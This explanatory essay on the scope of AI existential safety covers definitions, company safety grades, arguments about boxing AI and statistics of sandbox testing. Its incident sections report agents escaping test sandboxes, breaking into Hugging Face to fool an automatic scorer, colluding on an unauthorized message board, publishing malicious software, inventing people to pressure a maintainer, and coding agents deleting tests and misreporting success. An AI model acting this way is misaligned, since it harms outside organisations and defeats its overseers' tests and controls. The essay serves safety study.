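# The scope of existential safety: from sandboxed AI systems to the effects of advanced AI on the world

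## What existential safety means

Existential safety is the aim of keeping artificial intelligence (AI) from causing human extinction or a comparably serious loss. Researchers agree on this aim more readily than on what counts as achieving it. A developer may have done enough once its system behaves well in tests, or it may be that nobody has done enough until the combined effects of such systems on the world are acceptable, which is much harder to achieve.

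Suppose a company builds an AI agent that buys and sells grain. Engineers run it a thousand times in a simulated market with no link to the real one. It obeys the law, follows its instructions and stops when they tell it to. Ten thousand firms then adopt it or a rival product. Firms that keep human traders go bankrupt, prices move faster than any person can follow, and after twenty years nobody remembers how to feed a city without the machines. Then harvests fail, the agents respond badly, and nobody can step in, even though every copy of the original agent would still pass the engineers' test.

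An AI system that passes its tests can still fail in the world, partly because it runs many more times there. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, asked in November 2020 how anyone could know that an operation is safe to perform a million times in a changing world, given that it was safe the first thousand times in a controlled setting. If the runs are independent, being just 55% sure that all million will go well requires each to be safe with a probability of about 99.99994%, because 0.9999994 to the millionth power is about 0.55. A thousand clean tests are far too few to establish this. An agent that fails once in 100,000 runs has a 99% chance of passing all thousand tests, and should then fail about ten times in a million uses.

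Critch makes a parallel point about damage that adds up, such as pollution. If society can bear 100 units of damage across a million operations, each operation may cause 0.0001 units on average, an amount that a test of a single run could easily miss. (The post says 0.00001, apparently a slip.)

### Catastrophe, sandbox, deployment, alignment

An existential catastrophe is an event that causes human extinction or permanently and drastically reduces what humanity could become. This two-part definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) covers both parts with a single phrase, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. A world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would count, even with billions of people alive under it. A war that killed a billion people would not count if the survivors rebuilt. Permanence is the hardest part of the definition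 to apply, because people living under the dictatorship could not tell whether it would last eighty years or for ever.

A sandbox is a controlled environment in which people test or use an AI system while trying to limit its effects on the world. An environment with flawed containment is still a sandbox. Deployment means putting a system to use where its actions or outputs affect the outside world, even without a public release. For example, a company has deployed a model if its staff let the model write and run code on the company's working servers, even if no customer ever sees it.

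Alignment, as Critch uses the word, means getting an AI system to try to do, or to succeed in doing, what a person or institution wants. Researchers call the first "intent alignment" and the second "impact alignment". A medical system that tries to cure a patient but kills her through ignorance has only intent alignment. A system that competently helps a poisoner is aligned with the poisoner in both senses. Alignment is therefore a relation between a system and whoever it works for, while existential safety depends on what happens to everyone. Some people use "alignment" more broadly, to mean developing and using AI in keeping with human values. Critch thinks this goal is important but would prefer another name for it, perhaps "civilizational alignment", because technical researchers already use "alignment" in the narrower sense.

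### Three definitions

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) gives the narrowest definition, which covers only human extinction. Critch and Krueger chose this focus because computer scientists can hold a focused discussion about human survival and nearly everyone agrees that it matters, whereas discussing other future catastrophes from AI involves a lot of speculation. They also expect many of the same precautions to help against lesser catastrophes. Excluding outcomes such as a permanent dictatorship from the definition does not imply that they would be tolerable.

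Five months later Critch widened the definition of AI existential safety to mean preventing AI technology from posing risks to humanity that are comparable to or greater than extinction in moral significance. He thought this was close to Bostrom's usage. The wider definition covers the dictatorship, but it is somewhat harder to agree on, because people must first decide how bad extinction is. Someone who counts the loss of all future generations will require a far worse outcome before calling a risk existential than someone who counts only the people who die.

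The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, uses its *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* to sort research projects. Research counts if it analyses the most probable ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and which work would lower the risk. Technical work also counts if its success could help reduce the risk from highly impactful AI to "extremely low levels". Keeping self-driving cars from colliding or making AI systems more competent in general does not count automatically, but it does if the researchers have a coherent plan for generalizing the work and applying it to existential risk.

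The institute takes existential catastrophe in Bostrom's and Ord's sense, as a permanent and drastic loss of potential. A few cases show where the three standards part:

| Case | Extinction only | Comparable moral weight | Permanent loss of potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A dictatorship that nobody can ever overthrow | No | Yes, if it is about as bad as extinction | Yes |
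| A billion people die and the survivors rebuild fully | No | Depends on how one weighs a billion deaths | No |
| People live in comfort but machines make every decision for ever | No | Disputed | Probably |

The row about the billion deaths is hard to classify. Moral weight does not require permanence, so a recoverable disaster could in principle qualify under Critch's wording but not under the institute's. How to classify comfort without control depends on which standard of a good outcome is used, and no definition of safety can settle that by itself.

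### How bad, and from where

All of those differences concern severity, or how bad a harm must be before it counts. The cause of the harm is a separate matter, and people often misunderstand each other in arguments because they confuse the two. The cause may lie in the system, as when a model pursues goals its makers never intended. It may lie in how the system is used, as when an obedient model helps somebody design a pathogen. Or it may lie in society, as in the grain example, where neither the agent nor any one customer did anything a tester would flag.

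Critch and Krueger count only extinction, but they consider a wide range of causes, including development races, the economic displacement of humans, and human enfeeblement. They do not require AI to have human-level intelligence. Their central concept is prepotent AI, meaning AI whose deployment would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, in a way that humans could not stop or reverse.

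They also give a reason to expect that any extinction in the next century would come from human activity. Humans have survived natural hazards for 100 centuries. Under Laplace's law of succession, a rule for estimating the chance of something that has not yet happened, the chance of natural extinction in the next century is 1 in 102, or about 1%. They offer this as an upper figure and call the calculation naive, which it is, partly because nobody would be around to record a century in which the species died out. A rough number is enough for their comparison, though, because humans have no such record of surviving nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or advanced AI.

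Developers, by contrast, tend to narrow the causes they address. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of AI companies, Google DeepMind's safety team sorted severe risks in April 2025 into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, then concentrated on technical answers to the first two. Meta's current framework mentions people losing their skills and their capacity to oversee AI as it spreads through everything they do, but contains no binding commitment to assess or reduce either risk. This narrower focus is defensible, since a company can retrain its own model but has no such control over society. Someone else then needs to take responsibility for the structural risks.

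### Whether existential safety needs its own name

Some philosophers prefer not to separate extreme harms from other harms. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) hold that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Bias, surveillance and misinformation then belong to the field as fully as engineered pandemics do. Harding and Kirk-Giannini recognize that many researchers use the term more narrowly, but they claim that the broad concept is the best one to have. They judge a concept by whether it explains why the field's typical projects belong together and whether it helps to reduce the harm that AI does.

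On explanation, they point out that most technical safety work consists of experiments on existing models, and that the methods are largely the same whatever the size of the harm. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb instructions because of the text it was trained on. If the field covered only catastrophic harms, it would have to exclude much of the work that everyone already considers central to it.

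Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument about harm reduction compares two research communities. One ranks every project by how much harm it can be expected to prevent. The other does the same after excluding projects that concern present or lesser harms. They argue that the restricted community will miss good projects and leave useful experts out of political discussions. It would accept work on today's models only with the added premise that the lessons carry over to future systems. Two teams could run similar experiments, yet only the team already worried about catastrophe might state that premise. Harding and Kirk-Giannini call this gatekeeping, and their description fits the Future of Life Institute's research definition fairly exactly. They add that a company could talk about remote catastrophes while resisting effective regulation.

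One objection is that catastrophic risks would lose priority in so broad a field. They answer that such risks would lose only their automatic priority. Work on catastrophe should come first if, and only if, it prevents the most harm, and they suspect that it doesn't. Their argument is directed at any separate discipline for existential risk, so renaming the discipline would not answer it.

For Critch, AI safety covers self-driving cars as well as superintelligences, and he objects to people who say "AI safety" when they mean only existential safety. He wants a separate term for existential safety because he thinks the extreme case has its own challenges.

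There are two decent reasons to side with him about the term. One is that a name for the neglected aim makes its lack of funding easier to notice. Critch and Krueger quote Jason Matheny's observation that extinction risks are market failures, because no individual sees a benefit from paying to reduce them. Critch notes that robustness research, by contrast, rarely lacks support, because companies must make their products robust before they can sell them. A field that ranked projects purely by merit would correct for this difference. Harding and Kirk-Giannini stipulate that their broad community ranks projects this way, but real communities depend on grants and salaries.

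The other reason is that the continuity between small harms and large ones is a hypothesis. Critch and Krueger accept that solutions to present problems may carry over to more powerful systems, and that issues such as fairness and accountability could become existential as AI gains influence. They also warn that techniques that work now but fail later could create a false sense of security. Finding out which techniques will fail requires studying the extreme case specifically.

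So Harding and Kirk-Giannini seem right to criticize a separate discipline with its own venues and its own invitation list for policy meetings. Their criticism is weaker against the term "existential safety", because people can name an aim without creating a separate discipline for it.

### From 2020 to 2026

In June 2020, Critch and Krueger wrote that deployments of present-day AI posed no existential risk because the systems were too limited in both their capabilities and their scope of application. Both reasons have since weakened. On capability, the Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, across virtually every major operating system and browser, and wrote working exploits without human guidance. On scope, it reports that AI-enabled targeting featured prominently in the US military campaign against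 Iran. Neither fact amounts to an existential threat, but the claim that deployed AI is too limited to pose one now needs an argument.

Leading developers express some unease about their own models. According to the institute's summary of their documents, Anthropic's compliance framework treats loss of control as a concern about the basic controllability of AI systems, beyond individual harmful outputs. In its scaling policy, which sets out when it needs stronger safeguards, Anthropic concedes that AI systems will do much of the research behind risk assessment and may be very good at deception. OpenAI told the institute that a model with strong hacking ability and long-range autonomy could plausibly copy itself out of the company or sabotage internal research if it were inclined to try. Meta has added loss of control to its list of risk domains.

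These are conditional claims, without probabilities, about what models might do, not claims that a deployed model could end humanity today. The institute found no public, quantitative bound on the risk of a failure of control or alignment at any of the nine companies it graded.

Anthropic's policy also provides for formal Risk Reports. Under the policy, the company may decide to go ahead partly because it adds relatively little to the risk its competitors create anyway. When that comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report. The company's added risk could be relatively small even if the total risk were intolerable.

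### How graders use the term

"Existential Safety" is also the name of one of six domains in the institute's July 2026 index. The domain concerns companies' preparedness for extreme risks from future systems that could match or exceed human capabilities. Seven outside experts made up the grading panel, Krueger among them, though not every member graded every domain. They worked from evidence up to June 3 and from four indicators:

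- whether the company has published a credible strategy for catastrophic and existential risks
- whether it monitors and controls its models during internal use
- how much technical research relevant to extreme risks it publishes
- how far it supports outside safety researchers with money, mentoring or access to models

Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. Existential safety was the weakest domain across the industry. According to the index's key findings, no company scored above a C-, which is true, but the highest grade was a D+. On the index's scale, an F means no credible strategy and a D means a weak one with vague or incomplete plans. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, a syndicated press story, reports that all nine companies failed, but only six received an F.

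The three companies scored higher because of research and outside support more than planning. The Future of Life Institute found no explicit strategy at any of them for keeping human-level AI under control. It counted 46 relevant research publications from Anthropic since 2023, 40 from Google DeepMind and 28 from OpenAI, compared with 9 from Meta, 4 from Alibaba and none from the rest. The grades therefore reflect preparation and openness, and are of little use for judging danger. A frontier company with many papers gets a D+ and a company with less capable models and no published plan gets an F, even though the frontier company may well be more likely to cause a catastrophe.

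The index is also less strict about severity than any of the 2020 definitions. Its research indicator counts work that might plausibly help avert "large-scale risks", and elsewhere it describes the domain as covering "extreme" risks. The range of causes it considers varies by indicator. The strategy indicator includes preventing insiders from using AI to seize political power, and sharing the benefits if machines replace human workers. The other three indicators mostly concern what a company does about its own models or what it helps others learn about them.

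One reviewer commenting on this domain called alignment inadequate as a primary safety strategy, because the largest harms so far, including suicides and cyberattacks, arguably come from alignment working "too well", as when a model flatters a user in crisis or does what an attacker asks. This is a good point about alignment, and the poisoner's case illustrates it too. But suicides and cyberattacks are not existential harms on any definition. An expert grading existential safety cited them anyway, which is some evidence for Harding and Kirk-Giannini's view that small and large harms are hard to study separately.

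## What a sandbox can keep in, and why systems leave it

A developer can stop an AI system from doing harm by limiting what it can reach, or by making sure it would do no harm even if it could reach everything. Sandboxing takes the first approach. It can contribute to existential safety only if the system cannot get out of the sandbox and is still worth building when it stays inside.

### Confinement, containment and goal safety

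*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) separates the two approaches with a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to show which combinations of failures lead to an accident. In this case, the accident is a catastrophe caused by a superintelligence, an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. The paper considers one route to this catastrophe, in which an AI improves itself repeatedly until it has a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for enough power to dominate the world completely.

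Confinement means restrictions built into the AI's hardware or software that limit its effects on the world, so that it never gains a decisive advantage. Examples are cutting a system off from every network during tests and designing an "Oracle AI" that can only answer questions. Containment includes confinement, but also other AI systems that police the first one and measures that society takes outside the system. Goal safety concerns what the AI would do if it had a decisive advantage. For a prisoner, the cell is confinement, the police outside are part of containment, and sincerely no longer wanting to commit crimes is goal safety.

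In the fault tree, a catastrophe requires containment to fail and the AI's goals to be unsafe. These two failures are unlikely to be independent, because a system with harmful goals may have a reason to attack its containment. If each failure had a 10% chance and they were independent, both would occur 1% of the time. If containment instead failed 60% of the time against a system with harmful goals, both would occur 6% of the time. These numbers are illustrative; Barrett and Baum assign none.

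The tree also depends on a moral assumption that Barrett and Baum make for the sake of the model, that humanity losing control of its destiny is not in itself catastrophic. Anyone who rejects this and counts a comfortable life under machine rule as an existential catastrophe needs only the containment half of the tree. The tree does not cover the grain traders from the previous section, because none of those agents ever dominates anything.

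### The argument that a sealed system is useless

The best-known argument against relying on sandboxes has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI system is useful only through its effects on the world outside the sandbox.
2. Any channel that can carry useful effects can also carry harmful ones.
3. So a sandbox loses safety as the system inside it gains use.

In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine burying an AI's computers in a dozen meters of concrete and letting nobody near them. That AI would be safe but useless. They then imagine letting it talk to one person, Alice, in the hope that it will produce miraculous technology through her. To build things that no human could build alone, Alice has to take many steps she doesn't understand, so the AI can now act in the world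 through her.

Yudkowsky once played a boxed AI in a private chat and talked the other player into letting him out. He and Soares think that a sufficiently smart AI could probably do the same to a real gatekeeper, but their argument does not depend on this, because Alice could be immune to persuasion and still build the wrong machine.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow from the two premises. A water pipe can carry poison, and cities deal with this by testing the water. The argument also needs the premise that nobody can reliably separate the harmful outputs from the useful ones. Yudkowsky and Soares supply this premise for superintelligence, saying that checking that an invention does what it should and nothing else would be like checking a machine from an advanced alien race with a strong incentive to trick you. The premise may be false for weaker systems, or for outputs that are easier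 to check.

### Three tasks

Suppose first that the system's job is to prove theorems. It needs no information about people or places, and its output is a formal proof that a small program can check line by line. A mathematician can rely on the result without trusting the system or even following the proof, provided the checker works and the formal statement matches what she meant. The developers could release only the checker's verdict. Some danger remains, because people can use true theorems to do damage. A valid proof that a certain fast method factors large numbers would let people break much of the encryption on the internet.

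Finding a drug requires far more. The system has to know a great deal of chemistry and human biology, much of which would also help somebody design a poison. Its output is a recipe that nobody can check by reading it, so a laboratory makes the molecule and tests it in cells, then in animals, then in people. A trial with 3,000 patients has only about a 3% chance of including a case of a harm that affects one patient in 100,000, and a short trial cannot reveal what happens after twenty years. Still, the number of people at risk grows in stages, and doctors can stop at any stage. Trials and regulators provide most of the protection, and would do so without a sandbox.

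A system that advises a government needs current information about people and institutions, and its advice gets worse as that information ages. Nobody can properly check the advice beforehand, and often nobody can afterwards either, because a finance ministry cannot rerun the year with a different budget. Both the benefits and the harms come from officials doing what the system recommends, so a sandbox does almost nothing to contain them, even without a network connection.

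The argument is therefore strong for the adviser, weaker for the drug and weakest for the theorem. This supports the opposing view that developers could keep much of the value of AI at little risk by asking for narrow outputs that people can check. They could also leave information about human society out of the system, which might barely reduce its usefulness for tasks like proving theorems. Yudkowsky and Soares overstate what their argument shows about such tasks when they write that letting an AI affect the world means losing the safety "in the process".

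Yudkowsky and Soares's better reply is that competition pushes companies to loosen the constraints on their systems. An AI that can read a customer's email and browse the web earns more than one that can't, and they observe that Microsoft and Apple already offer AI with access to email, photos and calendars. If one company kept its system tightly constrained, a more reckless company's system would shape the future instead. The pressure is worst in contests such as wars and elections, where the side whose system has fresher and more complete data is likely to win. And as more groups learn to build capable systems, the chance that one of them is careless grows.

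This reply is about what developers will do, and it could be right even if narrow systems are quite safe. Its prediction about products has held up well. It is less convincing as a claim that nothing could change the pattern, because caution puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage only when rivals are free to be less cautious. A rule that bound all developers would remove much of that disadvantage.

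### A barrier that failed

The usefulness argument is about access that developers grant on purpose, but in 2026 agents under test also reached real systems that nobody had meant them to reach. Some broke through a barrier, and others were in tests already connected to the internet.

In July, OpenAI tested the hacking ability of several models in a sandbox, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that OpenAI never intended to release. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents had no direct internet access and could use the network only to install software packages. But they got out of the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

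According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent first left a note for other agents on May 12, during training, and the first unintended internet access came on May 26. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who responded to an outage in early July did not understand its extent. OpenAI repaired the affected service and resumed testing, and the agents soon regained internet access. The main intrusion at Hugging Face ran from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, four days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own models.

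The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data, along with credentials for the company's messaging platform. By July 19 they also had full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data. It quarantined the research model, delayed its frontier training runs and accepted strict controls on its infrastructure, which it says slow its research.

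Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. In a separate summary, Greenblatt (2026) attributes about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol and says the research model was the main one involved. The investigators looked almost entirely at July 7 to 13, and the scope of their work did not include assessing OpenAI's safeguards.

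Wijk and colleagues found that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI had first said that they broke in to get the test's solutions. Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Most agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but expected the scorer to check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the break-in gained them nothing.

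This case is evidence against the view that narrow, checkable outputs are safe. Each agent had to produce only a short secret code that a program could verify. The harm came from what the agents did while working, and much of that work went into defeating the check. A checkable answer keeps the risk low only if the system cannot reach anything else while producing it and cannot tamper with the check. A theorem prover that needs no outside tools could meet both conditions much more easily than a hacking agent can.

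The case also shows why one shouldn't multiply the two failure rates in Barrett and Baum's tree as if they were independent. The agents looked for a way through the barrier because they were willing to cheat.

### Tests that were already online

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes six runs in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access. They could reach the internet without breaking through any barrier because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that had built the tests, had left the connection open.

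In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model compromised one company's application, then stopped by itself once it concluded the target was real. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organizations before publishing, and neither had noticed anything.

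Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but the search was incomplete. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January. A wider search through roughly 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the cause. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models' written reasoning treated the real internet as part of the simulation. In September it admitted that it had inferred too much about the models' beliefs from what they wrote. When researchers restarted Mythos 5 partway through its run and gave it clearer signs that it was not in a simulation, it still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model that had stopped by itself usually continued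 when they repeated the experiment. Anthropic now attributes the behavior to biased reasoning and recklessness. It also believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been offline as intended. The two explanations are compatible, since the damage required both an open connection and a model that would use it for offensive actions.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had deliberately connected its agents to the internet because they needed to download tools and because it wanted to measure what the models could do with the same access as a capable human attacker. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, covers 122 runs of seven models. In 10 of the runs, between July 25 and 28, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the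 other two in a single run. These counts imply that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, or about one in five, included unsanctioned actions, although one agent took most of the actions in a single sustained effort.

In the worst case, that agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer, who refused. AISI stopped the tests within an hour of the first alert and has found no resulting real-world harm, but it acknowledges that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases.

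AISI stresses that no model escaped its sandbox. This is correct, because the sandbox was meant to protect AISI's other systems and no agent attacked them, but it did not protect the maintainer. To judge a claim that a sandbox held, readers need to know whom it was protecting. Since its agents could act on the outside world, AISI's test was arguably a deployment, and Anthropic's tests were accidental deployments.

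The usefulness argument applies to evaluators too. AISI opened its sandbox to the internet because it wanted a realistic measurement of the models. It had judged that risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It now requires a specific justification for internet access and advises that good containment should not depend on a model choosing to respect its boundaries.

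### Later cases, and what stopped the agents

In October, Trajectory Labs, an AI safety research company, ran an internet-connected test in which it told agents never to give up on finding the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist. According to the Polish news site GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* (2026), about 40 of them began probing the live website of Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, on October 20. Trajectory Labs then switched to a local copy of the site. *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 安全测试失控*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that some agents got past several further restrictions and reached the real site again. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch has not independently verified this. Trajectory Labs now recommends fully isolated sandboxes for tests of misaligned behavior, including tests unrelated to hacking.

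Other reports are harder to assess. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes thousands of agents trading test answers on an abandoned German wiki, but identifies them only as "believed to be" OpenAI's. METR (2026) made an initial scan of its own evaluations and found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties. In the confirmed cases, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI were all testing hacking ability with safeguards removed, and many of the tasks were impossible or misconfigured. These conditions are unusual, so the cases don't establish how far such behavior carries over to ordinary use.

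In Barrett and Baum's terms, confinement failed or was missing in all of these cases, but containment held, since no agent came close to a decisive strategic advantage. Much of what limited the damage came from people and systems outside the tests. Hugging Face's staff and its AI agents stopped the intrusion there, the public software registry automatically removed Mythos 5's package, and a person rejected the malicious code. Barrett and Baum include such measures by the rest of society in their definition of containment but omit them from their list of interventions, which in hindsight looks like a significant gap.

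These defenses may not work as well elsewhere. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, considers the Hugging Face break-in a significant loss of control, and Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes his warning that such events could easily occur in financial markets. The maintainer who rejected the malicious code had time to read it first, but nobody would have that time in a market where software agents trade faster than people can follow.

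## What good behaviour in a sandbox shows about behaviour in the world

Suppose a sandbox holds, and in n trials the system inside it never does anything its developers would regret. They would like to conclude that it will be safe in deployment, but for that they need three premises as well as the test record:

1. They ran enough trials to rule out any failure rate that would matter in deployment.
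2. Conditions in the trials were similar to conditions in deployment.
3. The system behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it.

Running more trials of the same kind helps establish only the first premise, because a system that behaves well only in tests would pass any number of them.

### How many trials it takes

Statisticians use the "rule of three" to estimate how high a failure rate could plausibly be when no failures have been observed. Suppose the trials are independent and each has the same unknown probability p of failure. The chance of n clean trials in a row is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance is 5%, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n.

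A thousand clean trials therefore leave room for a failure rate of 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 failures in a million uses.

Sandbox trials are good enough for catching common misbehavior. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions of people using AI agents to write software. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of the sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in around 2%. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert to a new format, then said it had converted the tests. By the rule of three, 150 trials have a 95% chance of catching something that happens 2% of the time. Fifty trials would miss it more than a third of the time.

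Critch's million operations need a far lower failure rate. For a 55% chance that all of them are safe, p can be at most about 0.0000006. Setting 3/n equal to that shows that a developer would need about five million trials without a failure to establish, with 95% confidence, that the chance is at least 55%. Raising that chance to 99% would take about 300 million trials without a failure.

The rule of three is arguably too strict, because it uses the worst failure rate that the record still allows. Laplace's law of succession instead averages over all possible rates, treating them as equally likely at the start. After n clean trials, the chance that the next m are also clean is then (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance that the next million trials are clean is about 55% after 1.2 million clean trials, but only about one in a thousand after a thousand.

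Prior knowledge can reduce the number of trials much further. Engineers understand steel well enough to show that a bridge is safe with a few load tests instead of five million truck crossings. A developer who understood an AI system equally well could use that knowledge in a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, and would also need fewer trials. Without that understanding, most of the evidence has to come from trials.

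Sandbox trials may provide less evidence than their number suggests, because trials of AI systems are seldom independent. Suppose engineers run 50 tasks 20 times each and see no failures. If the thousand trials were independent, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 0.3%. But if failure depends mostly on the task, the evidence is closer to that from 50 independent trials, and the upper bound is about 6%.

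### When the world differs from the test

Even after five million trials, a developer has learned only about the kinds of situation the trials sampled. Distribution shift is the difference between the situations in which people trained or tested a system and the situations it meets later. Suppose a system never fails in the 99.9% of uses that its tests represent, but fails one time in ten in the other 0.1%. Its overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000, and no number of further tests of the same kind would reveal any of these failures.

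Developers can narrow the gap between the sandbox and the world by testing models on records of real use. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation method uses recent data from the company's products to predict how often a new model will misbehave after release, including in rare ways. Outside evaluators generally can't do this because user conversations are private and companies usually cannot share them. OpenAI acknowledges that the most informative evidence about frontier models is often available only to the companies that built them.

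Even records of past use may not show the conditions a system will face after deployment. Critch points out that society creates many of the changing inputs it then has to cope with, and deployment can be one of the causes. In the grain-trading example, the simulated market behaved like the real one, which people ran. That market no longer existed once ten thousand firms had adopted the agents. Even if the engineers had copied every trade of the previous century into their simulator, it would have lacked the conditions created by so many firms using the agents.

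Critch nevertheless gives research on robustness to such changes only 1 out of 10 for helpfulness to existential safety. He thinks it would help more if researchers looked more closely at the many other agents a system will have to deal with.

Length of use also matters. OpenAI paused internal deployment of a model built for long tasks after several incidents, then wrote new tests based on the failures it had seen. It reports that better results on these tests led to safer behaviour in production, and it recommends that tests match the distribution and length of real tasks. This is a sensible way to improve a coding agent, but it requires failures to learn from, so it doesn't help if the first failure is catastrophic.

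Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, offer a more systematic way to judge how far a test result carries. The three work at Fujitsu Research of Europe and are mainly concerned with robots, industrial controllers and connected devices. They use "sandbox" more strictly than most people do, for a bounded environment in which testers can isolate the system, monitor it, intervene and preserve evidence. They compare this with other test environments that people often call sandboxes:

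| Test environment | What it can show | What it cannot show alone |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark: fixed tasks with a scoring method | How systems compare on one narrow property | Safety in deployment, or behavior outside the set tasks |
| Simulator: an artificial world | Behavior across many repeatable variations, at low risk | That the results hold in the real world |
| Testbed: a particular set-up of equipment and software | Repeatable results under stated conditions | That the results hold for other equipment, workloads or timing |
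| Cyber range: a contained network for practicing attack and defense | How attacks unfold and how defenders respond | Physical safety, unless the range links digital effects to physical ones |
| Digital twin: a virtual copy of a machine, linked to it by data | How the machine is running and what a change might do | Safety in deployment; the link may also give attackers a way in |
| Hardware-in-the-loop rig: real controllers connected to a simulated world | Whether real code and devices work together on time | Behavior in the field |
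| Regulatory sandbox: a legally supervised trial | What a regulator can learn from a limited pilot | Technical soundness or safety in deployment |

Their own version of a sandbox makes a claim easier to interpret because it records the conditions under which the evidence was gathered, but it supports no claim beyond those conditions.

Singh and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical robot that passes a large suite of simulated tests and then makes unsafe contact on a real workbench. The simulator idealized how the gripper gives under pressure and assumed perfectly regular timing. Somebody might also have poisoned the robot's training so that a particular object, which the testers never showed it, sets off dangerous movements. Each of these failures needs its own kind of test, so a better score on the original suite would not help with any of them.

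They therefore propose a "weakest-link" rule. A reviewer rates the evidence on up to fifteen dimensions, depending on the developer's claim, and the claim can be no stronger than the weakest dimension it needs. Averaging the ratings would let a very realistic simulator make up for the lack of any comparison with real hardware, which the weakest-link rule does not allow. The grain traders' thousand runs might rate highly for monitoring and containment, but they included no market full of similar agents, so they would give almost no support to a claim about such a market.

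The rule seems right for this purpose, but it leaves much to judgment, since someone has to decide which dimensions a claim needs. A reviewer who has not thought of a market full of agents will not mark it as missing. The rule also does not give a probability of harm. Singh and colleagues do, however, account for attacks on the test itself, which proved relevant in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool a scorer.

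### Models that recognize a test

AI models can increasingly tell when they are being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

In 2025, Needham and colleagues gave nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets and asked which came from tests and which from real use. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports the scores, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall. On transcripts of agents using tools, it scored 0.95 and human reviewers scored 0.996. In plain chat, the best models scored between 0.71 and 0.77 and the humans 0.81. Odd formatting and artificial web pages revealed some of the tests. The models also guessed "test" too often, and for some of them the question itself was a clue.

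A model that can tell when asked whether it is being tested may not raise the question unprompted. In March 2026 Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI published a study of when o3, one of the company's reasoning models, began to raise it. They looked at a stage of training meant only to make the model more capable, before any safety training. During that stage, the share of alignment-test runs in which o3 wrote in its reasoning that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, though none of its training tasks were alignment tests. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suspect that working out how it is being graded helps a model get high grades. If so, further training for capability may keep producing this behaviour.

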